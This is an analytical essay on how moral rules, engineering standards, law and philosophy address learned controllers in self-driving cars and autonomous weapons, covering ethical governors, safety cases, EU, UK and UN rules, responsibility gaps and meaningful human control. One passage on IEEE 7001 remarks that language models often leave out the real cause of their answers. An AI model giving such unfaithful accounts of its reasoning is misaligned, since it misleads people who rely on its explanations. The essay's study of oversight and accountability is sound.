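The limits described so far are physical, but engineers can also write moral limits. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in 2007, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. Its rules come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and it permits an attack only if

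$$\text{no prohibition forbids it} \;\wedge\; \text{at least one obligation requires it}$$

The default is therefore not to fire. If an attack passes, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would achieve the military aim with the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if the expected harm is out of proportion to the aim.

Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan demonstrated a prototype of the governor in simulation in 2009. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location. The scenario was based on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces held their fire.

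The governor can apply such a rule reliably because someone has already marked the cemetery on a map, but its rule against attacking civilians requires a judgement about each person. If the weapon detector reports that the man with the tripod is carrying a rifle, and the software therefore treats him as a fighter, the governor would permit the attack even though it had applied its rules correctly.

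### A planner that distributes risk

Arkin's rules mostly separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, designed a planner for self-driving cars that also chooses among permitted actions on ethical grounds. They published it in 2023. For each possible path, it estimates the risk to every person nearby, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It discards paths that put anyone above a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does so. It then compares the remaining paths by a cost that, in simplified form, is

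$$J = w_1 \bar{R} + w_2 D + w_3 M$$

Here *R̄* is the average risk, *D* is the average difference between people's risks and *M* measures how badly off the worst-off person would be. The full planner also accounts for who is responsible for creating a risk. Goodall's crash formula corresponds roughly to the first term alone.

Some invented figures show how the terms can conflict. A car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches. On the path close to the cyclist, the risks to the passenger, the cyclist and the oncoming driver are 1, 6 and 1 in a million. On the wider path they are 3, 3 and 4. The close path has the lower average risk (2.7 against 3.3), but the wider path has smaller differences in risk (0.7 against 3.3) and a lower maximum risk (4 against 6). If *M* is the maximum risk and the weights are equal, the terms add up to 12 for the close path and 8 for the wider one,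 so the car should take the wider path. It would take the close path only if the average risk counted more than seven times as much as each of the other terms.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a version that considered only the risk to the car's occupants, it shifted risk from other road users to those occupants, as its designers intended. This suggests that such a planner can work in varied traffic as well as in a few chosen dilemmas. But the simulator supplied the exact position of every road user, which real sensors can't do, and a neural network predicted where people would go next.

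### What explicit rules leave unsolved

Putting explicit rules around a learned core addresses part of the worry about it. Anyone can read the weights in the Munich planner and object to them, which isn't possible with a trade-off hidden in a network's millions of parameters. Engineers can also change a rule without retraining the network, which risks side effects elsewhere. Waymo, for example, could directly reverse the order of its cars' two duties around school buses, although that didn't end the incidents.

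An explicit rule can still be a bad one. Uber's rule against full braking in an unavoidable collision was explicit, but nobody outside the company had a chance to object to it. Explicit rules allow public scrutiny only if the company publishes them or a regulator reads them.

Rules that only forbid actions also leave many ethical choices to the network. A filter that keeps a car at least one metre from cyclists permits gaps of both 1 metre and 1.5 metres, so the network could choose the narrower, more dangerous gap on every pass. The Munich planner avoids this problem by scoring every path, but its designers have to set a weight for every ethical consideration in advance.

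The dependence on perception is harder to remove. In *LIBERO-Safety*, a planning program that knew every object's exact position had no collisions, but a real machine has to estimate those positions from its sensors. How much this matters depends on what the rule refers to. A rule against driving into solid objects needs only their distance and speed, which lasers and radar can measure without identifying the objects. Such a rule could have made Uber's car brake much earlier for Elaine Herzberg, because it wouldn't have depended on how the software classified her.

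A rule that gives children extra room is ethically better, but it works only when a network recognises the child. A car relying on one of the research detectors, which missed children more often than adults, would often fail to give children that extra room. Rules that draw finer moral distinctions generally depend more on learned perception. Engineers can limit the damage by having a cruder rule, which sets a minimum distance from any solid object, override the finer one. The car would then keep at least that distance from a child it failed to recognise as a child.

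## What engineering standards and civil law require

In much of the world, a manufacturer that builds such a rule into a car still has to convince a government authority that the car is safe. In the United States, the manufacturer at first makes that judgment itself. Engineering standards set out how to show that a car is safe, but engineers developed the older ones for software that people write line by line.

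### Why older standards fit networks badly

Aircraft makers use a software standard called DO-178C, published in 2011. Engineers divide what the software must do into detailed requirements and write code to meet each one. They must trace every line of code to a requirement and remove any line that serves none. They also measure how much of the code their tests run. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

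A neural network can pass these checks even if it performs badly. The tiny braking network, for example, computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). Two tests, at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, exercise all its code and both outcomes of each condition, and they would do so whatever weights training had produced. A large network repeats the same few lines of arithmetic a billion times, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all of its code. Its behaviour depends on the weights, but no weight has a requirement of its own, so engineers who removed every weight they couldn't trace to a requirement would have to remove them all.

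ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A trained detector can overlook a child in a dark coat even when the computer has done every calculation correctly, and the standard doesn't cover that kind of failure.

### Newer standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers must reduce known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is in effect a requirement about generalisation, though it applies to ordinary programs as well as neural networks.

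It is hard to know when the search has gone on long enough. One estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed as wartime codebreakers, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If there are *n*₁ such kinds among *n* recorded events, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If engineers record 10,000 cases of hard braking, and 40 kinds of case appear only once among them, about one future case in 250 would be of a kind they had never recorded. This estimate depends on next year's roads resembling this year's, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

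ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. It requires engineers to specify what the training and test data must contain, check the data for gaps and wrong labels, and argue that the trained network meets its safety requirements. Explainability is one of several properties that can support this argument, so an opaque network can comply if the other evidence is strong enough.

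The American standard UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address, including how the company chose its training data and which rare objects the data might lack, but it sets no pass mark. An independent assessor reviews the case. The company must also choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, if one of its claims was false. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

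The United Nations has made the safety case part of international vehicle rules. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two instruments that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is for countries with type approval, where an authority must approve a design before it can be sold. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect as Regulation No. 185 six months after that notification unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries with different systems, such as the United States, can adopt into their own law.

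The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving both require a manufacturer to demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on pass/fail tests. This suits learned software, since engineers could tune a network to pass a fixed test, but it requires officials who can judge an argument about machine learning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal put to the forum in March 2025, which warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes".

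The draft guidance doesn't define exactly who the competent and careful driver is. Manufacturers must explain how they apply the idea, and no approach is preferred, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Two companies could therefore meet the same regulation by comparing their cars with quite different imaginary drivers. According to the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs, the working group will discuss this comparison in The Hague from 7 December 2026, along with end-to-end systems, in which one network handles every step from camera image to steering. Final drafts of the group's amendments may not arrive until January 2029. The motoring federation FIA seems right to welcome the rules, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

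### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A network that flew an aircraft alone would therefore need further rules. EASA (2026) was still presenting the document as a proposal in September 2026. The agency had planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

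EASA had set out much of the technical approach in a 2024 concept paper. Applicants have to define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that the data cover those conditions completely and representatively. They also have to give quantifiable bounds on generalisation, such as the one from Hoeffding's inequality. The paper's guidance on opacity separates what a pilot needs to know during a flight from what engineers and accident investigators need to know afterwards. EASA's slides on the new proposal add a duty to examine the data for biases that could affect people's health and safety.

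The bounds alone can't show that a system meets aviation's strictest target. For a large airliner, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Applicants therefore have to combine test results with a design in which no single network can cause a catastrophe.

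ED-324, which American engineers call ARP6983, is the industry's attempt to replace the tracing of code. In its drafts, engineers use requirements to write specifications for the data and the trained model, then check that the software on the aircraft reproduces that model exactly. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standards bodies responsible, were aiming to publish it in June 2026. It still appears to be unpublished, since EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from that same month, lists it as under development. Covering controllers trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, will take longer. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for them.

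### Standards for any industry

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for Class II, but engineers can still identify the properties they need to demonstrate and the methods for doing so. For Class III, they can't identify such properties and methods. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. Part 1 of its successor, TS 22440, will contain some. TS 22440 was still in draft in spring 2026, when the comment period closed on Part 3, a set of worked examples.

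IEEE 7001, from 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. At level 3 a user can ask a robot why it did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. A company can use the scale to specify or assess a product, but the standard doesn't require a particular level. It defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision. A robot that answers through a language model might appear to reach level 3 while leaving out the real cause of its action, as language models often did when a hint had changed their answers.

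### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A made-up example shows how a safety case works. A company wants to run a shuttle at up to 30 kilometres an hour (8.3 metres per second) on a few town streets, in dry daylight. A trained network finds pedestrians in the camera images. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 8.3 \times 0.5 + \frac{8.3^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 11 \text{ metres}$$

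The company therefore claims that the detector detects a pedestrian from at least 12 metres away in all but one encounter in 10,000. This claim depends on other claims, each with its own evidence and doubts.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians in time | 30,000 recorded encounters without a late detection | Very few of the encounters involve children |
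| The recordings represent these streets | Counts of who walks there, by hour and season | A new school would change who walks there |
| The shuttle stops operating in rain or darkness | Tests of the software that recognises them | Other unfamiliar conditions, such as low sun on wet leaves |
| A laser system brakes if the detector fails | Track tests with dummies | A parked van can hide someone from both systems |
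| The tested network is the one in the shuttle | A comparison of the files | Every retraining requires new evidence |

The company has to count encounters rather than single images, because a person half hidden by a hedge may be hard to recognise in every image. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 20% of single images but gets 20 images before the shuttle is too close. Treating the misses as independent would make the detector look much better, since the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.2²⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a failure support the claim of one failure in 10,000.

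The 30,000 encounters support the claim only for pedestrians in general. If 2% of them involve a child, that leaves 600, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of one in 200 on the failure rate for children. Supporting the original claim for children would take 30,000 encounters with children, or 1.5 million in all. The company could stage some of the encounters with child-sized dummies, run the shuttle more slowly near schools, or acknowledge in the safety case that it can claim less for children.

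The laser system helps less than it first seems to. The chance that both systems fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{detector fails}) \times P(\text{laser fails} \mid \text{detector fails})$$

If the laser system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 regardless of what the detector does, the shuttle misses one in ten million. But the people the detector misses are often partly hidden. If the laser system also misses one in ten of them, the shuttle misses one pedestrian in 100,000, a hundred times as many.

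Once the shuttle is running, the company can check its claim by comparing the detector's output with the laser recordings. In 200,000 encounters a month, the claim allows about 20 late detections. If the company counts 45, the claim is almost certainly false, because that many would be very unlikely by chance. The count leaves out pedestrians whom both systems missed, so a low count is weaker evidence for the claim than a high count is against it.

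A safety case can show that the shuttle meets its target, but not that one late detection in 10,000 is acceptable to the people crossing the road. Either the company or the law sets the acceptable rate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties that match all three properties that make networks hard to trust. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must check them for bias. Users must be able to interpret the output. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it, and the developer must help them guard against automation bias. The system must also be accurate and robust, including against poisoned training data. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these duties and leaves the details to technical standards.

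Those standards are late. The duties were to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which includes dispatching ambulances, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a network on new data changes its design.

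The Act applies hardly any of its duties directly to high-risk AI in cars and aircraft, because these products already have their own approval systems. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery, including factory robots, into the same group. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, since the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The obligation for cars and aircraft is looser, since it only requires the Commission to take the requirements "into account".

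To find out whether the pedestrian detector misses dark-skinned people more often, engineers need to record people's skin colour, which European data law protects as sensitive. The 2026 regulation allows developers to process such data when they have no other way to detect bias. On a plain reading, however, this permission doesn't apply to high-risk AI in cars, so a carmaker would need another legal basis for the check.

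The list of sensitive uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. If a network that times traffic lights is meant only to keep traffic moving, and it gives someone with a walking frame too little time to cross, its maker could argue that it has no safety purpose and did not malfunction. ISO 21448 filled the same gap for cars.

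### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already the legal standard for people. A driver who falls below it commits careless driving, and one who falls far below it commits dangerous driving. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, so it's a better comparison than the average driver in Waymo's statistics.

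*Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for applying the test. The consultation ran until 9 September, and ministers expect to put a statement to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The department rejected a numerical target, partly because there will be too few self-driving cars to measure whether they meet one. British roads have about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover some 600 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse.

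The principles therefore describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That inference is doubtful for a network. An examiner can infer a lot from how a person handles twenty junctions, because people who handle them well tend to share other abilities, but a network might have learned only something specific to those twenty. Yearly monitoring will provide some protection, but only after the cars are on the road.

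Under the principles, developers who use data from human drivers should choose drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Cars should also follow the Highway Code, under which drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 miles an hour. A company that trained a network on ordinary motorists and got an average gap of 1.02 metres would meet neither standard.

Another principle is that cars should improve safety for everybody and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Cars that made adults much safer and children only slightly safer would seem to comply, since nobody's risk would have increased. The accident-prevention charity RoSPA warned the government that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The department left explainability out of the principles and intends to deal with it elsewhere.

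### Self-certification in the United States

No federal authority in the United States approves a new car's design before the car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. None of these standards tests how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek a recall later, as it did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Some states also require permits for robotaxis.

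*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had asked for an exemption for a similar vehicle and received approval in July. The investigation of Tesla concerns the missing controls, so the company could resolve it completely without showing anyone how its network treats pedestrians.

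The UN's global technical regulation could eventually change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on a draft that included a safety case. According to the proposal, countries in the agreement normally start a process to adopt some or all of such a regulation. A country that decides it can't do so only has to give written notice of the reason.

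### The German rule against choosing victims

Hardly any of these documents deal with who should be harmed when harm is unavoidable. The clearest rules come from the 2017 report of an ethics commission that Germany's transport minister set up, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Under its twenty rules, protecting people takes priority over protecting animals and property. If an accident is unavoidable, a car must not choose between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Those who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't, so a car shouldn't swerve onto a pavement to save its passengers.

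The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, yet it allowed that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. These positions can be compatible if the programmer decides before anyone knows who will be in danger. Suppose a car must hit either one person on one path or five on another, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one alone. A policy of hitting the one gives each of them a one-in-six chance of being hit, instead of five in six, so all six have reason to accept it in advance. Once the car is heading for particular people, the person standing alone no longer benefits from the policy. The argument also depends on everyone having roughly the same chance of being the one alone, which isn't true of someone who always cycles alone.

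The ban on personal features also affects planners that multiply the chance of a collision by the likely harm. Because older people suffer worse injuries from the same impact, a planner that accounted for this would steer towards the younger person. It would then be distinguishing by age, even though nobody had ranked young and old lives. To obey the rule, its designers would have to leave age out of the injury estimate. The rule doesn't clearly cover the motorcyclist with a helmet, since a helmet isn't part of a person's constitution.

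Since 2021, German road traffic law has required a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles adopted the same ban and added that cars may not prioritize the lives of people inside over those of people outside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules. In 2020, an EU expert group recommended that developers also look at how ordinary driving distributes risk, including whether cyclists and pedestrians bear more than their share.

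These laws are easy to apply to a program with a line of code about age. But a network may have learned a weighting that nobody programmed, and engineers could find it only by testing, such as by running thousands of pairs of simulated crashes that differ only in who is in the way. Often failing to detect children wouldn't count as a weighting, because a car can't weigh a child it hasn't detected. A manufacturer could therefore obey the ban and still sell a car that hits children more often than adults in the same situation.

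### What no standard yet measures

None of these standards and laws contains a test of whether a controller responds to what matters morally and ignores what doesn't. Engineers could build one from the same kind of paired scenes. A car should approach more slowly when the person at the kerb is a small child rather than an adult, and its speed shouldn't change with the person's skin colour or the price of their coat. The draft British principles call for consideration around children and disabled people, but they don't specify how much slower the car should go.

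There is also no measure of how much danger a controller creates for other people in order to save its passengers time. Take a 200-metre street beside a school. Driving along it at 30 kilometres an hour instead of 20 saves 12 seconds. If the higher speed raises the chance of injuring a child from one to three in ten million trips (invented figures), the car accepts one more injured child for every

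$$\frac{12 \text{ seconds}}{2 \times 10^{-7}} = 6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

saved, or about 17,000 hours of driving time. Every controller that chooses a speed has some such exchange rate, whether or not anyone chose it. No standard yet requires a manufacturer to estimate the figure, publish it or keep it within a limit.

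## Who answers for a machine's decisions, and the case of weapons

If the car beside the school hits a child, her parents will want to know who is to blame. The company may truthfully reply that nobody chose the speed, because the network learned it in training. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is to blame in such cases.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Responsibility for an ordinary machine is fairly easy to assign. The operator answers for how they use it, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't work as the manual describes. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement:

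1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine acts on what it has picked up from experience, which nobody wrote down and people generally can't read.
3. Its makers and users therefore can't fully foresee or control what it does.
4. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for the harm it causes, and the machine can't be responsible either.

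The harm then falls into a responsibility gap. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, quotes Matthias's explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

Matthias thought that programmers lose control by degrees. They lose some when a network replaces rules that they could correct, and more if the machine keeps learning by trial and error while people use it. Mistakes then become part of its normal operation, since it has to try actions that may turn out badly. Learning during use is less common than Matthias expected. Engineers usually keep a controller's weights fixed between updates, so they can at least test the network that people will use.

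The word "foresee" is ambiguous in the argument. As with the weapon detector, people may be able to foresee how often a machine will make mistakes but not which particular ones it will make. If responsibility requires foreseeing the particular mistake, Matthias is right that there is a gap, but the same gap exists whenever a factory makes a million brake cables and three of them snap. If foreseeing the rate is enough, there is a gap only where nobody knows the rate. Nobody knows it for a network in unfamiliar conditions, although the network's owner may know that the conditions are unfamiliar.

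### Sparrow's version for weapons

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom the court could try when there is no pilot, and considers three candidates.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. If so, the army accepted that risk. The more the aircraft learns for itself, the less its choices reflect those of the programmers. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

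Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander who sent the aircraft, though she looks like a better candidate because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that go astray. An artillery officer chooses the target, even if the shell misses it, but the aircraft chose its own target, and the commander's orders didn't determine that choice.

Sparrow argues that the aircraft can't be responsible for the deaths it causes, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

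The argument about the commander is the weakest of these. If she knows how often the weapon picks a wrong target in conditions like today's, she is much like the artillery officer, who can't predict which shell will go astray. If she doesn't know, she can decide not to launch the weapon. Sparrow's conclusion is more convincing when someone has misled her. Suppose the manufacturer reports one wrong target in 1,000, measured at a quiet gate, and the true rate in battle is one in 20. Blaming her would then be unfair, but the manufacturer would bear considerable responsibility.

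### Answering for the risk

Many critics reply that whoever starts an unpredictable machine is responsible for the risk. Calderonio defends a strong version of this view by imagining a factory where a person presses a start button and robots build a car. One day a part is missing, and instead of halting, the robots make a substitute that nobody designed. Calderonio argues that the robots still haven't acted, because they only carried out a process that a person started and that they couldn't refuse. Human control has shrunk to pressing a button, but it still exists. Sparrow's commander could have left the weapon switched off, and she could foresee that it might make mistakes, so she can be blamed.

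One objection is that people respond to outside triggers too. Calderonio answers that an alarm clock may wake you, but you can still stay in bed, whereas the factory can't decline to build the car. Another objection is that machines, like children, come to do things nobody taught them. The reply is that children eventually act without anyone telling them to, while an AI system still needs to be activated and given an input.

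These replies may show that the machine isn't responsible, but they don't establish whether the person who presses the button is, or to what degree. Calderonio concludes that this person "assumes full responsibility for the system's output", and also treats entering a destination in a self-driving car as pressing the button. Together, these claims would make a robotaxi's passenger fully responsible for a child it hits, which can't be right. The passenger's choice was necessary for the accident, but so was the work of whoever charged the battery. Responsibility depends on who knew about the danger, who could have reduced it and who stood to gain from accepting it, and for a robotaxi that is mostly the company.

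Calderonio admits to having no settled answer about who is responsible for harm that comes months or years after someone starts a system, because such cases don't fit the usual categories of intent, fault and causation. Blame can be hard to assign even when the harm is immediate. Suppose two commanders launch identical weapons on the same information, each with a 1% chance of killing a civilian, and one weapon kills a farmer. If the commanders answer only for the risk, they are equally to blame, or not to blame if the risk was reasonable. The farmer's family may still feel that somebody deserves punishment for the death. John Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

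The law of war crimes also has a gap. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, most crimes require intent and knowledge, so a commander who carelessly launched an unreliable weapon might not be guilty of one. The statute also holds commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control, but a machine has no intent, so it commits no crime for which its commander could be held responsible.

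### Liability assigned in advance

A law can state in advance who will answer for a machine's decisions, even if philosophers still disagree. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised company to answer for how a self-driving car drives, and generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If a case is so technically complex that the injured person can't reasonably prove a defect, a court can presume there was one if that seems likely. This makes it somewhat harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability because its network is opaque.

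Such rules can get the child's parents compensation without anyone having to explain the network, and they give the company a financial reason to make its cars safer. But a company that pays isn't necessarily at fault. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent future harm). Compensation alone closes none of these gaps, because an insurer can pay the parents even if nobody explains the accident to them or takes charge of preventing the next one.

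Liability also works much better on roads than in war. The parents can sue a company in their own country. The family of a civilian killed abroad can rarely sue the army responsible, and American courts also give military contractors considerable protection. A state owes compensation for its violations of the laws of war, but the claim normally belongs to another state, which may be unable to enforce it if it lost the war.

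Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further, offering a proof that no scheme can fully divide responsibility among individuals once machines are autonomous enough. The theorem applies to groups in which people and machines influence each other in a loop. They measure a machine's autonomy, Λ, by multiplying how often it acts outside human approval by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. The scheme must assign all the responsibility for every kind of outcome, but nobody's share may exceed what they could foresee.

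A simplified calculation shows how these demands collide. Suppose that each of *n* participants can foresee, and so bear, a share of at most 1 − Λ. Together they can bear at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than the whole when

$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold in the theorem has this form. With two participants and an autonomy of 0.6, each can bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.8, so a fifth of it belongs to nobody.

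The proof makes the problem precise but doesn't settle it, because the limit on each share restates Matthias's first premise mathematically. Someone who thinks a commander answers for knowingly launching a weapon she can't predict will reject that limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga also leave room for shared responsibility. Courts already allow an injured person to claim the whole amount from any one of several wrongdoers without working out each one's share.

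### Whether there is a gap at all

Other philosophers question the responsibility gap itself. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology doesn't create one, and Peter Königs asked in 2022 why one would be a problem. If everyone who built, tested and used a machine took proper care and it still killed somebody, perhaps the death was simply an accident. People die in landslides without anyone being to blame, and nobody thinks this is a problem for morality. If someone didn't take proper care, that person is to blame, so there is no gap.

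The argument holds for many accidents with ordinary machines. But unlike landslides, controllers are released deliberately, to make money or win a war. A company that releases one chooses to expose strangers to its mistakes, so it owes them an account of why the risk was acceptable, even if it did nothing careless. The argument also depends on knowing what proper care is. Engineers have agreed on that for road bridges over many decades, but not for networks that pick their own targets, and the manufacturer of such a network may be the only one able to say what more it could have done.

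### Meaningful human control

Another response is to prevent responsibility gaps by requiring machines to stay under meaningful human control. The phrase became popular among campaigners against autonomous weapons after 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it more exactly in 2018 with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

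Suppose the guards have orders to stop people with weapons. The detector tracks the reason behind those orders if replacing the man's tripod with a rifle changes its output but replacing his brown coat with a green one doesn't. This condition can hold even when nobody is watching. Conversely, a person can press a button before every shot without meeting either condition, if she has no idea what the weapon has found or why.

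Each of the three properties of networks makes the conditions harder to meet. A detector that has learned a shortcut may track the right reasons at the gate but not on a battlefield. Opacity makes it hard for anyone to understand the system well enough for tracing. And because conduct depends on training data, an update can change how a weapon behaves and leave its operator's understanding out of date.

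The usual proposal is to have a person approve each attack, but that person may not have time to assess it. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes six attacks an hour, she has 30 seconds for each proposal, working without breaks. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that some of them spent about 20 seconds approving each target from an AI system called Lavender, which they knew was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is correct, a person approved every strike but exercised very little judgement.

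On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's conventional software had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If the software had been a neural network, they would have had just as little time and probably less chance of working out what had gone wrong.

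An operator may also have time but not understand the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. This is a modest demand, since a user can know when a weapon fails without knowing how it computes. But someone must first have found out when it fails, and perhaps nobody has done so for a network in new surroundings.

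Tracing can lead to someone other than the operator. In the case of Waymo's remote assistant and the school bus, it leads partly to whoever let a single "No" release the car. The two conditions don't specify how reliably a weapon must track the right reasons, or how well someone must understand it, for the control to count as meaningful, and nobody has established either threshold.

### Whether machines could obey the laws of war better

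International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and to take precautions to spare civilians. It forbids attacks if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, argues that machines might eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do, because machines don't panic or take revenge. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

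Arkin's best argument concerns self-defence. A car approaches a checkpoint and doesn't stop. Let *p* be the probability that it carries a bomb, *L* the loss if the guards hold their fire and it does, and *H* the harm if they shoot and it doesn't. Shooting has the lower expected cost only if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is to say

$$p > \frac{H}{H+L}$$

If the four soldiers at the checkpoint and the family of four in the car count equally, the threshold for shooting is one half. Frightened soldiers who count their own lives five times as heavily will shoot once *p* exceeds one in six. If only a robot is at risk, *L* is close to zero, and the robot can wait until it is practically certain before shooting.

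However, a remotely operated robot would have the same advantage, and a person would still make the decision. Autonomy has an advantage over remote control when an enemy jams the radio link, as often happens to drones in Ukraine, or when an attack comes too fast for anyone to respond. These are good military reasons for autonomy, but they don't show that the machine chooses its targets more lawfully.

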